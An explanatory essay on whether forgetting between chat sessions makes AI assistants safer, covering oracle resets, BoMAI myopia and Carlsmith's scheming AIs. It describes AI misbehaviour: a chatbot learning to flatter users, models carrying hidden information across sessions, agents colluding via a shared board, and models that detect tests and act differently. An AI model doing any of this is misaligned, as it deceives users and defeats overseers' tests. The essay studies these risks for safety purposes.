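# Stateless chat assistants, persistent memory and safety

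## What is a stateless chat assistant?

A chat assistant is a program that answers a person's messages with text from a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Early chat assistants were what engineers call stateless, meaning that they carried no information from one conversation to the next unless someone supplied it again. A user who had explained her job one day had to explain it again the next. In February 2024 OpenAI began to give ChatGPT a memory that lasts between conversations, and its main competitors have since done the same. This change matters for safety because the lack of memory, though it annoyed users, may also have protected them.

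### From a context to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. Here $w_1 \dots w_n$ is the context, which is all the text the model receives, and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token. If the context is "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "Lyon" a low one. Software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a reply.

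A network's weights are the numbers inside it that turn a context into probabilities. Training sets them, and they don't change in ordinary use, however many people chat with the model. One drawback, as Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Meets Brain*, is that the weights hold no information about events after training ends. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model trained before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Without web access, it may well name France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. If a user corrects it, the correction will hold for the rest of that conversation, but the model will name France again for the next user.

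A model with weights $\theta$ gives the next token the distribution $P_\theta(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, which depends only on $\theta$ and the context $w_1 \dots w_n$. Two people who send the same context to the same model therefore get answers drawn from the same distribution, regardless of what either of them told it the day before.

### Why a chat seems continuous

The software around the model makes a conversation of more than one turn possible. The software puts the user's messages and the model's replies into one transcript, usually with opening instructions that the user does not see, and at every turn it sends the model the whole transcript again with the new message at the end. The model therefore processes the user's single conversation as a series of separate documents, each a little longer than the last.

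According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which outside programs reach Claude is stateless by default, "so you send the full conversation history with each request." OpenAI's guide to managing conversation state likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". Under Google's *Manage application history*, the developer's application stores the messages and chooses which to send. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to keep the transcript on their own servers, so that the developer only has to send the new message. The earlier text still has to go into the context, however, and OpenAI still bills for all of it as input.

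Anthropic adds that developers can write the earlier replies themselves instead of using Claude's. A developer could send a transcript in which Claude recommends a restaurant it never actually mentioned, and the model would have no other record to check the transcript against.

Users can see the same thing in guessing games. Suppose a user asks an assistant to think of an object and tries to guess it in twenty questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model, as Shanahan and colleagues explain, generates each answer afresh to fit the answers already given. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. In a similar test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a user interrupts a game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to ask about the secret word, and the model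 replies that there is none and that its talk of having one was role-play. The change of object is better evidence than the model's statement, since a model's account of itself is just more generated text. Shanahan and colleagues also note that an easy fix is to let the model write the object down where the user cannot see it. Many current models do write hidden reasoning before they answer, but a developer who uses OpenAI's interface statelessly has to send that hidden text back with the next request, so it too is part of the context.

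The context has a maximum size, the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a "working memory". Some chat products drop the oldest messages once a conversation fills the window, and others replace them with a summary. An assistant can therefore lose the start of a long conversation before the conversation ends.

A session is one conversation or task, from its first message until the software discards its context. No process inside the model erases anything when a session ends. The software stops sending the text, and the next session starts from a different one. (The manuals call a single request stateless. An assistant is stateless in the sense that matters to its users when the same holds from session to session.)

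Philosophers debate what, if anything, persists during a session. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that a user's conversation partner is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread, rather than as the model or any one machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such a partner to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even if many machines serve it in turn. On this view, an early chat assistant persisted for exactly as long as the transcript did.

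### Three places where information can persist

Information about a user can be in the context, in a store outside the model, or in the weights. A user might mention a nut allergy on Monday while asking for hiking snacks, then ask for a korma recipe on Tuesday. Many kormas contain ground almonds or cashews, so it matters where her allergy is recorded.

On Monday her remark stays in the transcript. If she asks for a cake recipe ten minutes later, the model receives the allergy together with the request and can leave out the almonds. On Tuesday she opens a new chat, and the context contains only the company's standing instructions and her one line about korma. The recipe is likely to include nuts, which are common in korma. The allergy was never in Tuesday's context, so the assistant did not overlook it. She can type it again, or she can continue Monday's session by reopening that chat, in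 which case the software sends the old transcript along with her new question.

While writing a reply, the system also keeps intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes this cache as transient, short-term memory. The system can rebuild the cache from the text at any time, so it is a faster form of the context rather than a fourth place.

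An **external store** is a file or database outside the model, from which software copies material into later contexts. Persistent memory is information from past sessions that a product keeps in such a store and copies into later sessions. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the first version of ChatGPT's memory was very simple. The model could send a note to a tool called "bio", and the note then appeared in the context of future conversations. For example, the model might save the line "User has a nut allergy" on Monday, and Tuesday's context would then contain that line as well as the request. If $c$ is the request and $m$ is the note, the stateless assistant draws its answer from $P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ and the assistant with memory draws its answer from $P_\theta(\cdot \mid m, c)$, with the same weights $\theta$.

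So a good model can still get the korma wrong. The software may not have saved a note on Monday. Or the store may hold hundreds of notes, and the software, which fetches only those that resemble the request, may miss a note about an allergy when the question is about curry. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, raised this doubt about search by similarity. Notes also go out of date. *Learning to Remember*, by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes memory from a large context window or a search tool because memory requires decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and how to delete. If a doctor tells the user in June that she was never allergic, the software or the user has to correct the saved notes. She can delete the allergy note herself, since ChatGPT from the start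 let users read their saved notes and delete them one by one.

**The weights.** The company could instead train the model further on Monday's conversation. Training replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, and the answer now comes from $P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid c)$. The assistant could then respond to the bare request with a korma without nuts, even with no note in the context. Changing a model's weights after release based on new experience is called continual learning. It differs from persistent memory, although people often describe both by saying that the assistant "learns about you".

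The big chat assistants do not store personal facts in their weights from one day to the next, for good reasons. All users normally share one set of weights, so a fact about one of them would go into everybody's model unless the company kept separate weights for each person. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a fact such as a user's birthday is hard to locate in the weights, that methods for removing it are still immature, and that each new fact requires more training. Han and colleagues judge that external stores best support permissions and records of deletion, and that memory inside the model supports them worst.

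Researchers are still working on storing memories in a model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model held a user's facts this way. It did well on recent material but lost facts as they aged, and it could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. The second failure would be a serious problem with allergies, because a user with no recorded allergies may still have some. The proposed remedy is to check the answer from the weights against a text store, so the system would still need external storage. Zhoubian and colleagues also survey designs, such as Titans, that update some of a model's parameters while it is running. Today's products use fixed weights, but a later generation may not.

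### What the assistant can use and what the company keeps

"Stateless" describes only what the assistant can draw on when it answers. The model is one part of a product, and the company that owns the product may still log every chat, store notes for later sessions, or keep chats to train the next model.

OpenAI's guide describes each request as stateless, and also says that the company saves responses for 30 days by default, unless the developer switches this off. If the developer attaches a response to a stored conversation, the 30-day limit no longer applies. (OpenAI says that it does not train on data from this interface without explicit consent.) Anthropic offers organizations a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which it does not store data from covered features after returning the response. Under OpenAI's default, a server holds a record of the allergy, but the model has no more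 access to Monday's chat than it would under zero data retention.

Training on old chats is a slower way for them to influence later sessions. If a company used Monday's conversation to train next year's model, that conversation would have some influence even though the assistant was stateless both before and after the update. It would be more likely to change the model's general habits slightly than to preserve a detail such as one person's allergy.

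Whether an assistant is stateless can also depend on which mode a person is using. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that ChatGPT may use when memory is on. ChatGPT also has a Temporary Chat mode, which neither uses memory nor updates it, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

A user can supply information again by retyping it, as with her allergy, but she might also paste Monday's reply into Tuesday's chat. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) showed that a model can encode information in its output and recover it when that output comes back as input, so a person can carry information between sessions without knowing it.

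For each benefit that people have credited to stateless assistants, the question is whether it came from forgetting or only seemed to. Forgetting clearly gave users only partial privacy. An early assistant might have no trace on Tuesday of an allergy that a user had mentioned on Monday, but the allergy could still be on file somewhere. If she had told the assistant something false on Monday, forgetting alone kept the falsehood out of Tuesday's context. Goals are harder to classify. Any lasting tendency that training had put into the weights would be present in every new session, so a lack of memory might not make an assistant myopic (acting only for results within the current stretch of interaction), although some people expected it to.

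## Why might forgetting between conversations make an assistant safer?

Researchers proposed making an AI forget, as a safety measure, about a decade before chat assistants became popular. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied a hypothetical Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions and might be far more intelligent than any human. The paper concluded that an oracle could be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Because people act on the answers they get, an oracle with its own goals could pursue them by choosing what to tell people. One precaution in the paper, credited to the philosopher Toby Ord, is to reset the oracle after each answer.

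### Resetting an oracle

Suppose an oracle values its own continued existence, meaning the thread of computation that is now running. It might use a long series of answers to win its operators' trust and then persuade them to connect it to the internet. If the operators end the thread after every answer, the thread that planned this would be gone before it could benefit, so this kind of oracle has no reason to start.

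The reset also stops an oracle from using later answers to gain resources for an earlier question, because it is no longer working on that question. Suppose one person asks for the best possible estimate of sea levels in 2100, and more computing power would improve the estimate. Without a reset, when the next person asks how a government should spend its research budget, the oracle might recommend a new supercomputer, which it could then use to keep refining the sea-level estimate.

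But Armstrong and colleagues say that the reset is useless against an oracle that values any successor like itself. Such an oracle would achieve its goal if a later copy got the internet connection. It might not even need to leave the copy a message, as long as it could expect the copy to have the same goals and notice the same opportunities. A reset returns a system to its starting state, including any goal that was part of that state. A chat assistant's starting state includes its weights, which are the same in every session.

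The 2012 proposal also allowed the operators to add the oracle's earlier answers to its database. After a reset, the oracle would not remember the conversation but could still look up what it had said. This would make it more useful, but it would also open a way around the reset, because, as Salem and colleagues found, a model's own outputs can carry hidden information between sessions assumed to be independent.

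### Small tasks

Ord's reset cuts a system off from a future it cares about. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that many highly capable systems would not care about the future at all. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a wide range of final goals would give an AI reasons to pursue the same subgoals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that the thesis applies only if the final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version wouldn't need one either. For a task with a limited scope and duration, pursuing long-term subgoals would waste resources, and developers who optimize a system for the task would tend to remove such waste.

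I think the condition about duration is doing most of the work here.

Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a system could pursue even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject.

The safety that comes from giving an assistant a small task does not depend on forgetting. A translation system that stores a client's preferred terms has persistent memory but a small task, while a stateless assistant that runs a company's advertising for a year, one session at a time, has a large one. Early chat assistants forgot everything between sessions and did little except write short replies, so people can easily mistake the safety that came from their small tasks for an effect of forgetting.

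### Containing a fault

A more everyday argument for forgetting is that it keeps faults in one conversation from spreading to the next. A conversation can go wrong because the user says something false, the assistant misunderstands her, or a document she pastes in contains hostile instructions. The next session starts clean if the fault lies in the context, the software soon discards that context, and nothing else carries the effects forward. Willison suggests starting a fresh chat when a model makes obvious mistakes or refuses a valid question for some odd reason, because doing so may get it back on track.

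Many faults lie in the model's weights, which forgetting a conversation does not change. If training has made a model wrong about which medicines are safe to combine, it may give the same bad advice whenever a user asks. Forgetting also throws away corrections, such as a user's reminder of who won the 2022 World Cup.

The software also doesn't always discard the context soon. When a session was a dozen short messages, a fault had little time to do damage. Assistants that write software or do research can now work on one task for hours or days, and a mistake made in the first hour can affect all the work that follows. Ordinary conversations have a milder form of the problem. Liu, Zheng and colleagues describe in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* how unsupported premises can accumulate over the turns of a conversation. For example,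 a user might suggest that her colleagues are plotting against her, and the assistant might go along with it to be supportive. Both messages then become part of the context for the next reply, and ten turns later the user and assistant may be treating the plot as fact. A new session would remove it from the assistant's context, but the user would still remember it.

The remaining condition, that nothing else carries the effects forward, has weakened most. Many assistants can now read and write files, so effects can carry over even if users don't paste in old replies. A coding assistant might misread a specification and record the mistake in a comment. In a new session the next week, with no memory of the first, it may open the file and treat the comment as an instruction.

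Earlier sessions can affect a stateless assistant only through $c_k$, the context of session $k$. If the assistant reads files, then $c_k = (q_k, e_k)$, where $q_k$ is the user's request and $e_k$ is whatever the assistant reads from the files. Since $e_k$ may depend on what the assistant wrote in sessions $1$ to $k-1$, the model and the files together can carry state between sessions, even though the model itself is still stateless.

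Sessions that run at the same time can affect one another in the same way. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files through a shared board.

Whether forgetting stops a fault from spreading depends on what the assistant can write to and who reads it afterwards. For faults in the context, it works well in a plain chat window with no tools, but much less well for an agent with a shared folder. In both cases, ending the session doesn't undo what has already happened. The user may have taken the tablets, or the agent may have sent the email.

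### Testing under the conditions of use

Forgetting also makes an assistant easier to test. Only the weights and the context shape a stateless assistant's replies, and testers have the same weights as users. If testers can also produce the contexts users will send, their results should predict what happens in use. For example, if they send one context 1,000 times and get three harmful replies, they can expect a rate of roughly three in 1,000 for anyone who sends that context.

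Persistent memory breaks this link, because the stored notes in the context differ from one user to the next. The number of cases to test can also grow very quickly. If testers divide sessions into ten kinds, such as medical questions and homework help, they have ten kinds to cover without memory. With memory, the order of earlier sessions may matter too, and six sessions in a row can follow $10^6$, or a million, different sequences. Most of the differences probably won't affect safety, but testers don't know in advance which ones will.

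The weak point is the assumption that testers can produce the same contexts as users. That was more plausible when most contexts were short. The number of possible histories grows with every turn of a long session, just as it grows with every session in an assistant with memory. Liu and colleagues argue that tests of single turns can miss failures that depend on this history. Their pilot therefore uses 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. Each simulated user has three conversations: one in which the researchers periodically bring the assistant back to what is known, one that opens with a single safety instruction, and one with no intervention. Language models then score each of the 27 conversations as a whole. A pilot this small, with no real users, can't establish how often such failures happen in practice. It does show how much more work it takes to test a conversation than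 a single reply, even when the assistant forgets everything afterwards.

Tools make it even harder for testers to recreate the conditions of use. An agent's context may contain a web page that someone edited this morning, or a message from another agent that no tester has seen. A capable model might also detect from a prompt's wording that it is being tested, and behave differently. Forgetting makes tests a little harder to detect, because the model cannot compare a prompt with those from earlier conversations, but its training data may include descriptions of similar tests.

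Even so, the advantage is real. If a user reports a dangerous reply from a stateless assistant, the developer can take the transcript, run it again and see how often the problem recurs. (The same clean slate means that the assistant can't notice when someone has split a dangerous request over five separate chats.)

### Plans, grudges and bonds

The most ambitious argument for forgetting is that an assistant without lasting state cannot build up a plan, a grudge or a bond. The argument is strongest for grudges, because a grudge requires a record of a particular person and what that person did. If a user insults a stateless assistant on Monday, nothing in Tuesday's context refers to the insult, so the assistant has no basis for treating her differently.

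When an assistant forgets between conversations, a user has to introduce herself each time. This may remind her what she is talking to, which gives her some protection against becoming attached to it. But she remembers the conversations, and if she talks to the assistant every night for a year, she can still become deeply attached.

An assistant that forgets between conversations might still continue a plan, because the situation often holds enough information to work out the next step. A chess program given a position from the middle of a game can usually continue the attack without knowing the earlier moves. Its aim is always to win, and it works out the plan again from where the pieces are. A stateless assistant with a lasting aim in its weights could do something similar with a code repository or a company's files. It would lose any part of the plan that left no trace in them, but it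 might not need to remember that it had a plan.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design that accounts for the connection between memory and goals. They say an agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. Having a goal means preferring one outcome to another, which they argue requires a persistent state to keep track of the preference. They claim that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers of losing human control, so removing one should prevent most of those dangers.

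One proposed system, Scientist AI, would form theories about the world and give probabilities for the answers to questions. It would have no persistent goals, and its only actions would be to compute those probabilities. Each question would go to a "fresh instance" with no internal memory of earlier questions, so that identical questions would get the same result. This is a stricter condition than statelessness, since a stateless chat assistant can give different replies to the same context.

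Forgetting is only one of several safeguards in the design of Scientist AI. The developers would train it to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for changing anything in the real world. They would also try to ensure that every question had a single correct probability, because a hidden agent could use any choice between equally good answers to influence events. Chat assistants are trained very differently. Bengio and colleagues note that a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals in their sense, but that developers typically give it some through instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) and reinforcement learning from human ratings. A user or developer can also write a goal into the context at every turn.

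They also explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. Chat software does much the same within a session by resending the transcript, which includes the results of any tool use. A chat assistant that forgets between sessions therefore still has a working state during each session, and that state lasts for days if the session does.

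Even without memory of past conversations, a model may be able to work out its situation. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could do so from clues in the question. They suggest leaving out any mention of the AI or, where that is impossible, asking about an imagined world in which the AI has no effect on anything. Neither precaution suits an ordinary assistant, because its users want it to know what it is and to help with their real affairs.

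Forgetting may make it harder for several AI systems to carry out a plan together. Drexler argues that collusion is easier when the same parties deal with one another repeatedly and can all see what the others do. Systems that make single decisions, with no memory of earlier decisions and little view of one another's, have less chance to start cooperating. But he also lists similarity between systems as a condition that helps collusion, and sessions of one chat assistant are about as similar as systems can be, since they run on the same weights. If those weights contained a harmful tendency, thousands of separate sessions might act on it without any agreement between them.

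### Did anyone choose forgetting for safety?

Little evidence suggests that the makers of the big chat assistants left out memory to make them safer. Willison describes forgetting as a fundamental limitation of how the models work, and features such as ChatGPT's memory as ways around it. Forgetting was also convenient for engineers, because any available server can handle a request that contains everything the model needs.

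Drexler expected good engineering to lead to something like this safer arrangement without anyone having to insist on it. In his discussion of collusion, he says that it is natural to apply fixed copies of a system, which have no memory, to many different problems, and that this "incidentally" produces decisions made without knowledge of earlier ones. But engineers may stop finding the arrangement convenient, as happened when users wanted assistants that remembered them.

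The closest a large product came to deliberately using forgetting for safety was in February 2023, when Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five turns. Long conversations had produced hostile and erratic replies, and Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model. After five turns, the user had to clear the context and start again. Microsoft was using forgetting to contain a fault, but the chatbot already forgot between sessions, and the change only limited how long a session could last. Microsoft began raising the limit within days.

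Scientist AI is a clear case of researchers choosing forgetting for safety, but it is a research plan and doesn't rely on forgetting alone. In commercial assistants, forgetting was a by-product that gave some protection. A by-product can protect people as well as a planned safeguard, but developers are less likely to have measured its effects or to ask what should replace it when they remove it.

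## Does an assistant without memory lack long-term goals?

An assistant that forgets every conversation can still have long-term goals. Its actions can serve results beyond the current conversation even if memory brings it no information from earlier ones.

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by reinforcement learning. They score the model's behaviour with a number called a reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward behaviour more likely. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which they add up the reward. A system is myopic if it chooses actions only for their results within the current episode.

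An episode can be shorter or longer than a session. A session contains many episodes if the developer scores each reply separately, but one episode can cover a year of sessions if the developer scores the assistant by whether a customer renews her subscription. Deleting the transcript each night doesn't change the length of the episode in either case.

### A myopic agent that remembers everything

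Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, define myopia exactly for a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It works in episodes of $m$ timesteps. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and a human operator types a response and gives a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI follows the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that has the highest value of

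$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<(i,j)}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')} \,\middle|\, h_{<(i,j)}\right]$$

Here $r_{(i,j')}$ is the reward at step $j'$ of episode $i$. The sum runs from the current step $j$ to $m-1$, the last step of the same episode. The world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value under that hypothesis. If an episode has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, at step 7 BoMAI counts the rewards for steps 7, 8 and 9, but not rewards from the next episode.

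The remaining symbol, $h_{<(i,j)}$, is the history of everything that has happened since the first step of the first episode. BoMAI uses all of it to work out which world-model is most probable. If the operator gave low rewards for long-winded answers in episode 3, BoMAI can still use that information in episode 400. But it will not accept a lower reward in episode 400 to get a higher one in episode 401. Ord's reset erased an oracle's memory so that it could not benefit from a long plan, whereas BoMAI keeps its memory but gives no weight to rewards in later episodes.

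A short-term objective isn't enough to make a very capable agent safe, because the agent might find a way to seize control of its own rewards before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues' design therefore puts the operator and the computer running their agent, BoMAI, in a sealed room that no information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. By the time the operator can act on anything BoMAI told him, the rewards for that episode are final, so influence over the outside world can't increase them.

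Chat assistants have no such room. A user can ask for a recipe at noon, cook it, and return to the same chat in the evening to rate it. Events outside the chat can then affect the reward, even if the developer counts only one session.

The safety result for BoMAI is asymptotic, so it describes only the limit of very many episodes. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and along the way it could form a dangerous hypothesis, such as that its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator gave. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process after he left that would change the stored number. As long as nobody has tampered with the computer, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so BoMAI can't tell from experience alone which is right.

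To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues give less initial probability to world-models that need more memory to calculate what happens during an episode. A world-model that uses $\ell$ memory cells gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. They assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. Under this and some other assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless world-models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

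The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" takes. For the period before that, the paper offers only informal arguments, such as that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards. BoMAI also can't be built as described. Its list of possible world-models must include the true one, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues present it as a theoretical step that might inform practical designs later.

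Even a working BoMAI might give bad answers. Myopia removes a reason to pursue power outside the room, but BoMAI is still rewarded for convincing the operator, so a persuasive wrong answer can get as much reward as a correct one.

### Why a forgetful assistant might flatter

A system's horizon is how far into the future results count towards its objective. A system can have a short or long horizon with or without memory. BoMAI, for example, has a complete memory and a short horizon.

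| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory between sessions** | A translation system that its developer scores one sentence at a time | A chatbot that treats every user as a stranger, in the version its maker chose because the most users came back |
| **Memory between sessions** | BoMAI, which learns from all past episodes and counts only the current one's rewards | An assistant that keeps notes on its customers and gets its reward when they renew a year later |

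The chatbot without memory but with a long horizon is the least intuitive of the four. Suppose a user shows it a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer earns a reward of 1.0 now, and she returns with probability 0.6. A flattering answer earns 0.9 now because she notices it isn't very useful. But she enjoys it, and returns with probability 0.9. A return visit earns a further reward of 1.

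If the developer counts only this session, honesty wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If the developer also counts the possible return visit, the totals are:

$$\text{honest: } 1.0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.6 \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$$

Flattery now has the higher total, even though the assistant hasn't gained any memory, because the user remembers and comes back. Training on the second total would change the weights to make flattering answers more likely, so the assistant would flatter new users as well.

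The developer doesn't have to care much about return visits for this to happen. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on a return visit, from 0 (not counted) to 1 (counted in full). Flattery scores higher when $0.9 + 0.9\gamma > 1.0 + 0.6\gamma$, which means any $\gamma$ above one third. The gap grows if the developer counts more visits. If the same rewards and probabilities apply at every visit, the expected total over all visits is the reward divided by the probability of leaving, which is 2.5 for honesty and 9 for flattery.

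These numbers are invented, and real users may be less swayed by flattery. If users came back more often after honest answers, a longer horizon would strengthen the case for honesty. Counting return visits is dangerous when something other than good advice brings people back.

### When selection lengthens the horizon

A developer could try to avoid the problem by training only on rewards from the current session. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why that may not work. Its first example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users, for example by driving away the ones whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive to change users in this way hidden if the system behaves as though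 the incentive weren't there.

In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives it 0.5 less reward now than defecting would, but adds 1 to its reward at the next step. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting, so it has no memory of its previous move. The researchers made the learning algorithm count only the immediate reward. A myopic agent should then defect, because the immediate reward is always higher for defecting.

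With a standard learning algorithm, the agents almost always learned to defect. They often learned to cooperate, particularly in large populations, after the addition of population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent's learning algorithm was still myopic, but an agent that usually cooperated was probably benefiting from its previous cooperation when the agents were compared, so it scored better than the defectors and the selection step copied it.

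Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes produced the same behaviour without selection between agents. In three of five runs the agent continued to cooperate about 80 to 90 percent of the time, although the researchers had again set the algorithm to ignore future rewards. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated just before, so the algorithm credited the present action with some of the reward produced by the previous one.

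Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved the agents between copies of the environment, so that when one agent cooperated, another got the benefit. This brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection in most tests. Context swapping didn't work well in their simulated news service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles and affected which kinds of user came back. There, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more and made the mix of users shift faster.

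The simulation was built so that articles influence users, so it can't show how much real recommenders change people. It does show that a selection step can increase the effect without any change to the measure of success. A chatbot company could create a similar situation by training each version on ratings of single replies and then releasing the version that keeps the most users, which is a longer-term measure than the one used in training.

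### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if we know what a model's training incentivizes, we still don't know what goal the trained model has. BoMAI would choose its actions by calculating the formula above, but a language model's actions come from weights that past rewards have shaped, and it may not be trying to maximize reward.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether training could produce a model that performs well in order to gain power later. Such a model would need to care about the effects its actions have after the episode ends, which Carlsmith calls having a beyond-episode goal.

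Carlsmith warns that people use the word "episode" in two ways. The intuitive episode is a unit that seems natural to the developer, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action whose results directly affect how training changes the weights. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, but it could be much longer than one conversation. One of Carlsmith's examples of how the two can differ is Krueger's cooperating agents. Another is next-token prediction. As Carlsmith understands it, training also pushes a language model to do some of the work for later tokens in advance, so the incentivized episode is longer than a single token, even if a token seems like the natural unit.

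Even if a developer identifies the incentivized episode correctly, the model's goal may extend beyond it. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal "get gold coins within ten minutes" or "get gold coins over all time". Both could earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone wouldn't favour the shorter-term goal.

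One reason to expect the longer goal is that goals don't naturally come with time limits. If developers train a model to solve maths problems in five minutes, its goal may still include somebody solving the problem after the five minutes are up. A model might also measure time in tokens or mouse clicks rather than hours, and a limit of 100 clicks does little to determine which calendar dates matter. Similarly, a chat assistant's goal may not stop at the end of a session, even if that boundary seems obvious to the user.

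However, training never directly pushes a model to care about results beyond the incentivized episode, and it penalizes the model whenever pursuing such a goal lowers its reward within the episode. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is given five minutes to solve a maths problem and instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but it would earn a poor score.

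Developers can use this to look for long-term goals by offering the coin-collecting model more coins later if it gives up some now, and training it against taking the offer. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method as long as the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the offer to avoid being changed, and the test would no longer distinguish a long-term goal from a short-term one.

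He also considers whether training might make a model's goals extend further into the future because longer-term goals give it a reason to behave well. He has doubts, because training makes many tiny changes, each of which has to improve the reward, and a model that cares about results slightly further ahead may not behave any better. He compares it to making very slight adjustments to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in order to make him devoted to the distant future. Still, he doesn't rule it out, since intuitions about what many small changes can achieve are often wrong.

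A more ordinary possibility is that an assistant could develop long-term goals because its developers want it to have them. A company might reward an assistant today for advice that looks likely to increase profits next year. The reward is immediate, but if the company judges the advice well, the assistant may earn the most reward by aiming at next year's profits.

None of these routes requires the model to remember earlier sessions, because the goal would be in the weights.

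### Do companies train chatbots to bring users back?

At least one published chatbot design has had retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, as a stated aim. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a Chai Research app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. It describes retention as the overall measure that companies often try to optimize. But retention is slow to measure, because a test of 30-day retention takes 30 days.

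They therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, on quicker signs of engagement, such as whether the user continued the conversation or asked for a different reply. For each turn, the chatbot produced several replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. The best version increased average conversation length by up to 70 percent. In tests with at least 10,000 new users in each group, retention rose by more than 30 percent compared with the same chatbot without the reward model.

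The scoring didn't need a record of the user's past visits. In the later versions, the reward model used only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or a couple of hundred words. So a system that used very little of the past and was trained on short-term signals still measurably affected what users did a month later. The developers wanted to bring users back and found a short-term signal that served that goal, but this doesn't mean that the chatbot had the goal itself.

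A developer can also make return visits part of the objective. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) does this for a recommendation system. Its ideal objective gives a reward of 1 if the user returns or takes some action within a set time, and 0 otherwise. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less. The total can include the results of many visits, unlike BoMAI's, which stops at the end of the episode. The practical version uses a learned model's predictions of what the user will do next.

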